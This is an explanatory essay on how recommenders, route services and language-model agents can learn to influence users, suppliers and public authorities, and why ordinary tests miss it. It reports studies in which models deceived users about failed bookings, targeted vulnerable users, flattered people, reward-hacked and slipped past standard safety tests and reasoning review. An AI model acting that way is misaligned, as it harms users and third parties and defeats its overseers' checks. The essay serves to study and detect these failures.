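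Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the article's topic. Users who liked what they saw came back more often, and the others less often. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict the next click. The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 copies of the recommender, with and without population-based training. In this experiment, population-based training copied the more accurate networks every ten steps.

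With selection, accuracy improved sooner, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. More accurate recommenders might change users more even without selection, so the researchers also compared the two groups at the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, users changed less with selection than with ordinary training, but above 60% they changed more. This suggests that only the more accurate recommenders benefited from shifting their audience.

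The recommender results are weaker evidence than those from the two small tests. Showing articles changed users whether or not there was any selection, because the researchers had built the simulation that way. They describe it as "an extremely crude representation of reality". The pattern held only when the mix of users changed faster than individual users' interests. The small tests are more convincing because adding only an outer loop made learners pursue a gain they had otherwise ignored. Moving learners between copies of the environment, which the researchers call context swapping, greatly reduced the problem in those tests.

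### The company as the outer loop

A company that compares versions of its product and keeps the best one is doing what population-based training does, though more slowly. Suppose the route service's engineers try a smaller penalty on minor roads because drivers have complained about a difficult highway junction. They introduce it in some cities, where it happens to move 400 of every 1,000 trips to a local road, and leave the old setting in similar cities. If each city with the new setting upgrades its road after 90 days, the average trip over the first year is

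$$\frac{90\times 22.4+275\times 18.0}{365}\approx 19.1\text{ minutes}$$

Trips in the other cities average 20.0 minutes, so the company keeps the new setting and introduces it everywhere. Nobody planned to influence the cities, but the company kept the setting because of how they responded, so this is learned influence. The engineers may credit something else for the improvement, such as drivers' dislike of the junction.

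Which setting wins depends on when the company measures.

| Trips compared | Old setting | Local-road setting | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–90 | 20.0 | 22.4 | old |
| Days 1–182 | 20.0 | 20.2 | old |
| Days 1–365 | 20.0 | 19.1 | local-road |
| Any one day after day 90 | 20.0 | 18.0 | local-road |

The last row corresponds to the surprising result with selection after every round. A short measurement period protects against learned influence only if it begins when the setting is introduced. If the setting has already been in use for long enough, even a short period can pick up the gain. For example, a company might ignore the first three months because drivers need time to get used to new routes, or it might compare a single week in cities that have had different settings for years.

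There is good reason to doubt that this would happen with roads, because the calculation assumes that every city responds. If the company keeps the setting for the whole year, trips average 22.4 minutes in any city that does not upgrade, and more than 72% of the cities would have to upgrade for the new setting to do better on average. The threshold calculated earlier was lower, at 39%, because a service that gives up after 90 days limits its losses. A company that copied its single best city would be easier to mislead. If only one city in ten upgrades and the company tries the setting in 20, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them upgrades. Krueger and colleagues similarly expect larger populations to fail more often, since they are more likely to contain an exceptional learner for the outer loop to copy.

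Random differences between cities also make the effect harder to detect. Suppose yearly averages in similar cities vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes for reasons unrelated to routing. Even if every test city upgrades its road, a company would need about 43 cities with each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few companies have that many comparable cities, and neighbouring ones are not independent if the same state agency pays for their roads.

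Noise slows selection but does not stop it. The local-road setting would still have the better average about 67% of the time with one city per setting, and about 83% of the time with five. A company that keeps whichever setting has the better average would therefore usually keep the local-road setting and its influence, though it would usually miss the difference if it required statistical significance.

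The delay is the strongest reason for doubt. If a city takes two years to upgrade a road, users take more than four years to break even, as calculated earlier. By then the company will probably have changed its routing many times for other reasons. No published account discussed here describes a company choosing its routing settings through year-long comparisons between cities. A routing system therefore seems unlikely to learn to influence major roadworks.

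The delay is much shorter for a news feed. In the earlier example, the feed lost 2.4% of its clicks for two weeks and then gained 2.0% once publishers had adapted. The net gain over 90 days is about 1.3%, so a comparison lasting one quarter would favour the change. But publishers usually serve a whole country or language, and a company has far fewer countries and languages to compare than cities.

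### How far ahead working recommenders look

Some companies train recommenders to plan ahead, so the simulations by Kasirzadeh and Evans have some bearing on real platforms, but most published systems have short horizons. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that even when a recommender serves the same users for months or years, its training often aims at short-term measures of success.

As a public example of reinforcement learning in a large working recommender, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a system that YouTube described in 2019. That system chose from millions of videos and improved viewing time, but it was only one part of the recommender. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues listed obstacles to using reinforcement learning for the whole task, including the huge number of possible recommendations and the difficulty of modelling people. They also noted that companies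 could retrain large models at most daily.

More recent systems often plan within a single visit. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform that compared reinforcement learning with a rule that considered only the next step. With reinforcement learning, users watched 8.85% more videos, and views of at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also uses rewards from one session, to train the stage that picks candidates for the feed. Its main evidence is estimates from logged data. One session is long enough for the strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, which took 30 recommendations, if real opinions changed that quickly, but it is far too short to capture slower effects, such as a publisher hiring a different kind of journalist.

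Pinterest uses early signals to optimise for longer-term outcomes. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether users will return to a saved Pin within periods of up to seven days. The company tested it for two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, and clicks on revisited Pins rose by around 1%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that long-term retention is difficult to optimise directly. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts retention, narrowed hundreds of candidates to a smaller set, and tried them in live experiments. In this approach, people do part of the long-range optimisation by using statistical tests to select the signals the model learns from.

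The audio recommender mentioned earlier, whose goals extend over several months, was in use in several parts of an app when its developers described it. It predicts whether someone will try an item and how strong a listening habit they will then form, and combines the two predictions. The design assumes that recommendations affect long-term satisfaction largely by creating habits around individual items. This assumption makes the problem manageable but limits what the model can learn. If recommendations led musicians or podcasters to produce different work, these predictions would not count that change as an effect of the earlier recommendations.

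Of these recent systems, the one in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) most directly involves the people who supply the content. It learns from the long-term value of the relationship between a user and an author. In late 2024, the video platform Kuaishou tested it on 20% of its short-video feed's users. Average viewing time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The researchers consider these gains highly significant at that scale.

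Kuaishou randomly assigned users, not authors, to the two groups. Both groups could therefore see any videos that authors changed, as in an A/B test of Facebook's ranking, so comparing the groups would miss most of the effect of authors' responses. If those responses produced a 1% gain in only one group, a platform that can measure a 0.021% change could easily detect it.

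## Assistants and agents trained on user feedback

Kuaishou's recommender can affect video makers only by showing their work to more or fewer people. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can affect people in many more ways because it composes its answers word by word. It can flatter them, leave out a drawback, cast doubt on their plans or give them false information. A model connected to other software becomes an *agent*, which can also book flights, edit files, send messages and carry out a plan over many steps.

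A language model may also need less trial and error to find an influence that improves its user feedback. The simulated recommender that polarised its users spent much of each session testing how they reacted. A language model has learned from a large amount of human writing, including sales pitches, quarrels and planning disputes, so it can often predict reactions it has never tested. In the road-upgrade example, an ordinary route service would have to divert 400 drivers for 90 days before its data contained any sign that the city responds. A language model could propose the diversion on the first day, because public documents describe how traffic counts affect decisions about roads.

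Training will strengthen such a proposal only if the feedback signal rewards it. Most experiments so far have used a much more immediate signal, such as a user's rating of the last reply.

### Simulated users and thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose answers were already almost entirely harmless. Other language models played its users and rated its replies with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The researchers then collected new ratings for the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

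Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users talked about wanting to take drugs or steal, and gave high ratings to encouragement, the model learned to encourage them. In a second setting, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions. In a third, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking software always failed with an error they could not see. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

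The fourth setting is the most similar to the road upgrade. Users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time. If they did, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The higher ratings came from a change outside the conversation, whereas a user who enjoys being agreed with rewards the reply directly. But the change took only one turn, and the researchers acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

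In the conversations about personal problems, the model learned to target the vulnerable users who rewarded harmful replies, even when they made up only 2% of users, and it behaved well with everyone else. It identified the vulnerable users from background information, such as a sign that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

To see why 2% can be enough, suppose vulnerable users give a thumbs up to 90% of encouraging replies and 30% of responsible ones, while the rates are reversed for everyone else.

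| What the model does | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 31.2% |
| Gives everyone responsible advice | 88.8% |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 90.0% |

Targeting raises the overall rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which a company might attribute to better writing. But in conversations with vulnerable users it raises the rate by 60 points, and the model can learn from those conversations separately during training.

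Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language often gave the harmful models about the same scores as the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. This is unsurprising, because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding conventional safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

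The experiment is good evidence that a language model can find and exploit a weakness in its ratings with little exploration. In the terms used earlier, training revealed the incentive. The experiment does not show how many real users would reward such replies, because the researchers designed the simulated users to do so. The people who would suffer from a theft the model encouraged did not rate its replies, so changing their behaviour would not have improved its ratings, and the harm to them was a side effect.

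### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI already used, which included whether answers were correct, helpful and safe. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data.

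Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Managers gave the favourable test results more weight than the testers' impressions. The release began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

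In this case, an outer loop selected the version of a real product that users preferred in the short term. OpenAI did not publish a separate test of the new ratings signal, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from it. The company also did not report any effect on people the users knew. The version lasted less than a week, so it is very unlikely to have benefited from a slow change in public life.

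OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people later regret, but the longer horizon also leaves more time for changes in users' surroundings to affect the feedback.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

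Many people who write for an audience now use language models to do it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when such a model learns from the audience's choices. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. Training reinforced the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the reasons these people gave.

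The table shows the results of the second method. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's text to the original model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns give the share of texts that another language model flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
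| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, Qwen's disinformation rate on social media nearly tripled. One post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, said 80 people had died, when the news article had reported at least 78 deaths. The rate of populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. All this happened even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

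The trade-off that El and Zou describe, competitive success at the cost of safety, is not consistent across their results. Llama became more engaging on social media while its disinformation fell. Qwen misrepresented products more often and gained almost nothing from it. Some of the paper's headline comparisons also combine different experiments. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained by the simpler method and the deception figure from Llama trained by the other. With the simpler method, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The "sales" are choices by simulated customers. Real people shown pairs of pitches chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so at least this gain was not limited to the simulation.

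The simulated audience did not change, so the models could not have learned to make voters more receptive to populism. The experiment is more informative about how publishers and parties might respond to a feed. The earlier example assumed that publishers take two weeks to adapt to a new ranking rule. If they trained models on the feed's engagement data, they might adapt in days, and the feed's operator would be more likely to see the benefit during an ordinary A/B test. The feed could therefore learn to influence its suppliers more easily, even if its algorithm stayed the same.

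### Feedback loops without retraining

A language model can also adapt to feedback without further training. An agent works from text that includes its previous attempts and their results, so it can build on whatever succeeded. When this makes the agent better at its task but also causes harm, researchers call it *in-context reward hacking*.

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, credit Pan and colleagues with identifying the problem in 2024 and define it by comparing an agent's record after round *t*, written *τ_t*, with its record after the first round. If *R_h* measures how helpful the agent has been and *R_s* how safe, in-context reward hacking occurs when

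$$R_h(\tau_t)>R_h(\tau_1)\quad\text{and}\quad R_s(\tau_t)<R_s(\tau_1)$$

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) defines reward hacking differently. In that study, a language model grades its own essays, and reward hacking means that its grades drift away from those of human readers. This definition doesn't require a side effect on anyone else.

Wan and colleagues had several models repeatedly rewrite tweets to increase engagement, as judged by another language model. Toxicity tended to rise in 76% of GPT-4's runs and 85% of those of Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger relative of the model in Williams and colleagues' study. Random drift would have produced a rise in about half the runs. GPT-3.5's figure was close to that, at 55%, though a statistical test still found an upward trend. When the researchers had GPT-4 list possible risks in advance and then selected among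 many candidate tweets for safety, the share of its runs with rising toxicity fell to 37%. Engagement still improved, which suggests that toxicity was an easy way to increase it but not the only way.

These models are old by now, but *COBALT* (2026) reports that even the latest ones show considerable in-context reward hacking when they write code. When given incorrect test results, the models revised their code to fit those results.

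An agent can link its routes to a slow public decision only if its record goes back far enough. An agent that sees only today's tweets cannot connect a road upgrade with a diversion that began three months ago. If it kept a daily log of its routes and travel times, it could notice the connection in a single city without retraining. Comparing successive versions of the model would show no change, because the influence would come from the log. Deleting the log would remove what the agent had learned, which is much easier than undoing training. None of these experiments lasted nearly long enough to test this.

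Agents pursuing a score can also harm outsiders more directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Unlike the simulated harms above, this attack was real, but it took place over a few days, so it is little evidence that an agent would cultivate a benefit that takes a city years to deliver.

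### Training on live feedback in practice

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a *router*, a program that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasoned at length. According to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the router continuously on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether the answers were correct.

The router was unpopular. Many users had expected a single model, as Fortune (2025) reported, and some suspected that OpenAI was using the router to save money, according to The Decoder. OpenAI soon let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. On 11 December 2025, it removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for users of the free version and the cheap Go subscription, as Gizmodo reported. According to an unnamed source cited by The Decoder, the router had reduced the number of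 daily users, because the reasoning models could take minutes to answer. These models also cost more to run, and the router had raised the share of free users who used them from under 1% to 7%. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI let people turn automatic switching on or off, and with GPT-6, users choose how much the model thinks, according to OpenAI's help page.

If the source is right, managers formed an outer loop that overrode what the router had learned. The router's training rewarded good answers, but managers also looked at whether people came back the next day. The router itself was unlikely to influence third parties much because, although it learned continuously from millions of real users, it could only choose which model would answer.

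A shopping agent has more scope to influence the world around it because its recommendations affect what sellers earn. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on conversations with Jingyan, an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. In the first stage, the model ranked products for 6,303 recorded sessions that had ended in a purchase. It earned a reward of 1 if it ranked the purchased product first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and so on. In the second stage, it learned from what customers said next, such as a complaint that a suggestion was too expensive.

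In tests on other recorded conversations, the trained model put the purchased product first in 42% of sessions, compared with 27% for the original model. It also dealt successfully with 60% of customers' complaints and requests, up from about 55%, as scored by another language model.

One of the paper's examples raises doubts about the second measure. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, but the original reply listed outfits that would arrive the next day. The trained model then recommended what appear to be two of the same outfits, now with a note about 30-minute delivery, and the judge counted the problem as solved. The example does not show whether same-day delivery was available. If it was not, the judge rewarded the same kind of false reassurance that the simulated travellers rewarded when they could not see that their booking had failed.

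Like Google's 2023 route model, the shopping agent learned from purchases that had already happened, so a single training run could not reward it for changing what sellers do. But Zhang and colleagues propose updating the agent regularly with new conversations. Sellers could rewrite product descriptions or change prices to suit the agent, and the next round of training would use the purchases that followed. This would be the kind of feedback loop that Perdomo and colleagues studied, not learned influence. An outer loop could still favour an agent for its effect on sellers, but a comparison between groups of shoppers would mostly miss that effect, as at Kuaishou. Zhang and colleagues did not measure effects on sellers.

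### Rules that change in response

In the studies so far, no public authority reacts to what the model does. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) simulated 72 systems of rules in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 were based on real regulations that had contained loopholes. One loophole was the "Texas two-step", in which a company moves its legal liabilities into a new subsidiary that then files for bankruptcy. The researchers removed the amendments that had later closed each loophole and tested whether a model would find it again.

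The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the simulation's scoring method, and wrote plans to get a high score. A second model turned each plan into specific actions and calculated the result. Training reinforced the plans that scored best. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it, and later plans that broke the rule received no reward.

Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes, but its plans exploited 61% of those that the real amendments had closed. The same model without this training found 54% in the same number of attempts. The model therefore seems to have had most of the ability from the start, which supports the idea that a language model needs little trial and error. It may also have read about some of the loopholes, since the researchers collected them from news reports, online forums and policy documents.

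Adding rules did not stop the model from exploiting loopholes, because further training taught it to use ones that were harder to detect. Similarly, a navigation app might keep finding other side streets as a town closed them one at a time. However, the simulated authority responded after every round of training, and always against the model, so a plan could never benefit from a new rule it provoked. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to get around public rules, but it could not have shown a model learning to influence the people who make them. For that, the simulated authority would sometimes have to help the model, as the city does when it upgrades the road, and only after a delay.

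A delay would make training much harder. Williams and colleagues also tried training their model on the results of up to ten steps of conversation, which is still far shorter than 90 days of traffic. Training was so unstable that it produced no more harm than training on one or two steps. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer horizons improve.

If a company told an agent to minimise travel times over the next two years, the agent could infer from its existing knowledge of road planning that filling a local road with traffic might lead the city to upgrade it. It might then divert traffic there even though training had never reinforced doing so. This would not be learned influence, but people trying to cross the road would wait just as long as if it were.

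Engineers might catch such a plan by reading the reasoning that many models write before they act. But when Williams and colleagues examined this reasoning in a model that had learned to target vulnerable users, they found that it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An agent's reasoning about the local road could likewise describe the diversion as a way to relieve the highway, without mentioning the city.

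## Why ordinary tests miss the influence, and which tests can see it

Most route services and recommenders produce no written reasoning for engineers to read, so a team has to judge a new version by its results. The team usually scores the version on old data, looks through some of its suggestions, and then tries it on a fraction of the users. Each of these tests holds part of the world fixed, such as the city or the publishers. This makes comparisons cleaner, but a test cannot measure the system's influence on anything it holds fixed.

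### Replaying the log

*Offline replay* estimates how a new decision rule would have done on requests that the service has already answered. For each request, the log contains the situation *x*, the suggested route *a* and the travel time *y*. If the old rule left some choices to chance, engineers can give more weight to the routes that the new rule would choose more often. With *p* as the old rule's probability of choosing the logged route and *q* as the new rule's, the estimate is

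$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{q(a_i\mid x_i)}{p(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

Suppose the old rule in the road-upgrade example sent a random 5% of trips down the local road. A log of 1,000 trips then contains 50 that took 26 minutes and 950 that took 20. The new rule would send 40% of trips that way, so each local-road trip counts eight times and each highway trip about 0.63 times:

$$\frac{50\times\frac{0.40}{0.05}\times 26+950\times\frac{0.60}{0.95}\times 20}{1000}=22.4\text{ minutes}$$

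This estimate is exactly right for the first 90 days and 4.4 minutes too high afterwards. A larger log would not fix the error, because every trip in it would come from a city that had not upgraded its road.

Replaying a log from after the upgrade gives the opposite error. Every trip on the local road now takes 15 minutes, so the replay predicts an average of 18.0 minutes for the new rule. If the company introduces the rule in a similar city where the local road hasn't been upgraded, drivers there will average 22.4 minutes, perhaps for years.

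### Simulating the reaction

A simulator can include the reactions that a log leaves out. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning those reactions from data rather than writing them by hand. They train a neural network on what users saw and chose in the past to estimate each user's preferences at the next step. To test a new recommender, they let it pick some items, have the model choose one as the user would, add that choice to the history and repeat. After many steps, they can compare the simulated users' preferences with those under another recommender.

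Preferences also change for ordinary reasons, so the method needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues suggest using the changes that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which they treat as roughly "natural". They then ask how much a person with those natural preferences would have enjoyed the recommended items. If a user's enjoyment of a video is 0.9 with the preferences the recommender produced but would have been 0.4 with the natural ones, the video adds 0.5 to the recommender's score for unwanted influence.

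In their experiments, the learned model predicted changes in preferences almost as well as a model given the true rules. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning scored 35% worse than a short-sighted one, although the short-sighted one also shifted preferences. But the users were simulated with rules taken from earlier work, so the experiments show that the method can recover a known reaction, not how real people react. The method also assumes a known relationship between preferences and choices, and it has to predict behaviour under a recommender that none of its users has tried. The researchers hope that logs from many different recommenders would help with this prediction.

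That remedy is much less promising for third parties. A recommender has millions of users to learn from, whereas a route service's logs might contain only a handful of road upgrades, each shaped by different political circumstances. Engineers would have to specify most of the city's behaviour themselves instead of learning it from data.

Language models can react quite differently from the real drivers or officials they stand in for. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gives one example in its title. In some runs, AI agents received plain numerical reports for 30 rounds and then a message containing a warning. In the next round, none of them took the road that the message recommended, and trips in the last 15 rounds averaged 91 to 96 minutes. Agents that switched from the warning to the plain reports settled at 67 to 74 minutes. The two messages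 differed in more than the warning, so the comparison does not isolate the warning's effect. Still, a planner who used these agents to predict drivers' reactions could expect a jam that people would avoid.

A simulator is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Engineers can vary the chance of an upgrade, the delay, the amount of congestion and the share of drivers who follow the advice. If the new version looks good only when the simulated city reacts, they have found a possible way for the system to learn to influence the city, before any real drivers use it.

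### Checking routes one at a time

Reviewers can also check each suggested route by asking whether it is legal, whether the road is suitable and whether the predicted time is plausible. These checks catch a route that sends a lorry under a low bridge, but they are poor at detecting the traffic that builds up when many drivers get similar suggestions. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) points out that apps send long-distance drivers onto roads not meant for them, sometimes to save a negligible amount of time, and that many such suggestions add up to heavy traffic.

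A reviewer could easily miss this influence. An accident on the interstate, for example, could send about 600 drivers down Hall Lane in Newtown. If the service plans a million trips in the region that day, a random sample of 1,000 routes will include an average of 0.6 that use Hall Lane. A reviewer who finds one will see that it uses a public road to avoid a traffic jam, and will probably approve it. Tests of language models miss rare cases in a similar way, as Williams and colleagues found when their models misled only vulnerable users.

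Engineers can remedy this by adding up the suggestions for each road and hour, multiplying by the share of drivers who follow them, and comparing the result with the road's normal traffic and capacity. They also need to repeat this for different levels of adoption, as in the Italian simulations reported in *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024). But a company can only add up its own suggestions, so three companies that each send 200 cars down the same lane may all find their totals acceptable. The totals also don't show how the town will respond.

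### A/B tests on a shared road

A live experiment lets real people react. In the usual A/B test, random assignment makes the test and control groups similar, but the comparison also requires that treating one group does not affect the other. When it does, statisticians call this *interference*.

Suppose the company assigns half of the 1,000 daily trips to the new rule, which sends 400 of its 500 trips down the local road. The control group gets the fastest route, which is the highway. Before the upgrade, the averages are

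$$\text{new rule: }\frac{100\times 20+400\times 26}{500}=24.8\qquad\qquad\text{control: }20.0$$

The test shows a loss of 4.8 minutes. This is twice the 2.4-minute loss that the same diversion would cause if the rule applied to everybody, because the 400 slower trips are now spread over half as many people.

After 90 days, the city upgrades the road. It is now the fastest route for up to 400 trips a day, so the old rule sends drivers there as well. If each group gets half of the 400 places, both have the same average:

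$$\frac{300\times 20+200\times 15}{500}=18.0\text{ minutes}$$

Everyone's trips are now 2.0 minutes shorter than before the experiment, but the test shows no difference. The test's result depends entirely on how the two groups share the road. If the new rule's drivers get *k* of the 400 places, they average 20 − *k*/100 minutes and the control group averages 16 + *k*/100.

| Places for the new rule | New rule | Control | Difference in the test | Actual gain from the upgrade |
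|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 slower | 2.0 |
| 200 | 18.0 | 18.0 | none | 2.0 |
| 400 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 faster | 2.0 |

With an even split, trips under the new rule would average 19.7 minutes over the first year, and trips in the control group 18.5. The company would probably drop the rule, even though the control group's trips got shorter only because the rule had filled the road. An outer loop that relied on tests like this would therefore select against the diversion. A simple comparison of average times before the launch and after the upgrade would show a fall from 20.0 to 18.0 minutes, which would favour the diversion. Many companies start with a much smaller test group, which would be too small to make the city react. If the new rule applied to 5% of trips, it could send at most 50 a day down the local road, far fewer than the 400 needed.

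Shared data can connect the groups even when they do not use the same road. Control drivers are sent to the upgraded local road quickly because both rules use the same speed estimates, and phones in the test group have reported that it takes 15 minutes. If the company kept the data separate, the old rule might keep using an estimate of 26 minutes, since nobody in the control group drives there. The new rule's drivers would then get all 400 places, and the test would show a gain of 4.0 minutes, double the true figure. Separating the data removes one kind of interference but leaves the other, so in this case the estimate goes from too low to too high.

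A/B tests of recommenders have the same problem when one model trains on clicks from both groups. Suppose the new version shows users unfamiliar videos, and some prove popular. The old version then starts recommending those videos too, because it trains on the same clicks, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Engineers can train a separate model for each group, but if only 5% of users get the new version, its model has a twentieth of the data it would have after a full launch, so the test may understate how well it would perform.

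A better design randomises in two stages. The company first assigns cities to different shares of treated trips, such as none, a quarter and a half, and then assigns drivers within each city to treatment or control. It can then compare control drivers across cities. In the example, control drivers in a half-treated city average 18.0 minutes after the upgrade, while drivers in an untreated city average 20.0. This is the 2.0-minute difference that the simpler test missed. The design requires many cities, and the company has to wait for them to react.

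### What Meta's control group was seeing

The A/B test in the example had a stable control rule. Facebook's control rule changed during the 2020 American election, and researchers have since disagreed about what a large experiment on the platform showed.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to study about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. For three months from late September 2020, a random group on each platform saw posts in chronological order while the others kept the usual algorithm. The chronological feeds contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and the people who saw them spent much less time on the platforms. The researchers found no significant effect on polarisation or other main political attitudes.

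Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its feed after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. The experiment therefore partly measured a temporary version of the algorithm, but readers might take its results as evidence that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

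The objection is strongest against the finding about untrustworthy sources. It weakens the result on attitudes less, since the chronological feed still differed from the algorithmic one in many ways. But if the emergency measures made the algorithmic feed milder, they might have made it harder to detect an effect that would exist in a normal month. The simplest remedy is to keep part of the control group on a frozen version of the feed and record every change to the version everyone else in the group sees. The record matters even more during a disputed election, when a platform may have good reasons not to freeze anything.

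Michael Wagner, who observed the project as an outsider, considered the research rigorous but described the academics' position as "independence by permission", because they depended on Meta for access and for knowledge of its systems. Researchers in that position could miss an undisclosed change to the control feed.

The experiment would have missed the algorithm's influence on publishers and politicians even if the control feed had been perfectly stable, because users in both groups read posts by the same authors. Turning the algorithm off for a whole country could have a larger or smaller effect than the experiment measured, or an effect in the opposite direction.

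### Switching a whole city on and off

A company can avoid interference between users by running a *switchback experiment*, in which everyone in a city gets the same version at any one time. The company alternates between two versions and compares the periods. Google's ten-city test is the largest published example for routing. Arora and Kreidieh call it the first large real-world study of using navigation platforms to improve traffic.

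For each city, the researchers used historical traffic patterns to choose about 100 stretches of road with recurring jams or heavy demand. The modified version of Google Maps penalised these stretches when choosing routes, so it preferred alternatives with similar travel times and road types. Over six months, each city alternated daily between the modified and the normal version. On days with the modified version, the change applied to every trip that would have used one of the stretches, though it altered the suggestions for under 2% of observed trips.

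The researchers estimated the effects with a hierarchical model, which allows the effect to differ by city and hour but uses results from other cities and hours to reduce the noise in each estimate.

| Outcome | Median change on treatment days |
|---|---|
| Speed on the chosen stretches | about +2% |
| Fuel consumption rate on the chosen stretches | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected stretches | about +0.35% |
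| Speed on all affected stretches at rush hour | about +0.5% |

The third row matters most for other drivers because it includes the roads that received the diverted traffic. In Atlanta, cars moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each of which had a smaller increase in traffic. Arora and Kreidieh report that these outer roads kept up their speeds and that people who do not use navigation benefited too. A test that compared individual users with non-users would have missed that benefit, since both drive on the same faster road.

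The 0.35% rise in speed saves a driver only about four seconds on a 20-minute trip. The published account covers speeds, fuel and emissions, but not noise or how long people wait to cross the roads with extra traffic. Google designed, ran and reported the experiment on its own product, using data that outsiders do not have.

Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024) identify four sources of error in switchbacks: effects that carry over from one period to the next, regular cycles, outcomes that stay high or low for several periods, and other experiments that run at the same time. Strictly alternating days handles the weekly cycle well because a week has an odd number of days, so every second Monday is a treatment day, which gives about 13 treatment Mondays in six months. A week of bad weather is harder to handle, because seven wet days provide less information than seven independent days would.

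Companies can gain precision by having different regions switch on different schedules. They can then compare a region that has switched with one still on the old version during the same storm. In *Cluster-Level Experiments using Temporal Switchback Designs*, Ferrari-Ortiz, Orellana-Montini and colleagues (2026) combined geographic groups with switchbacks to test prices at LATAM Airlines, which could not randomise individual customers.

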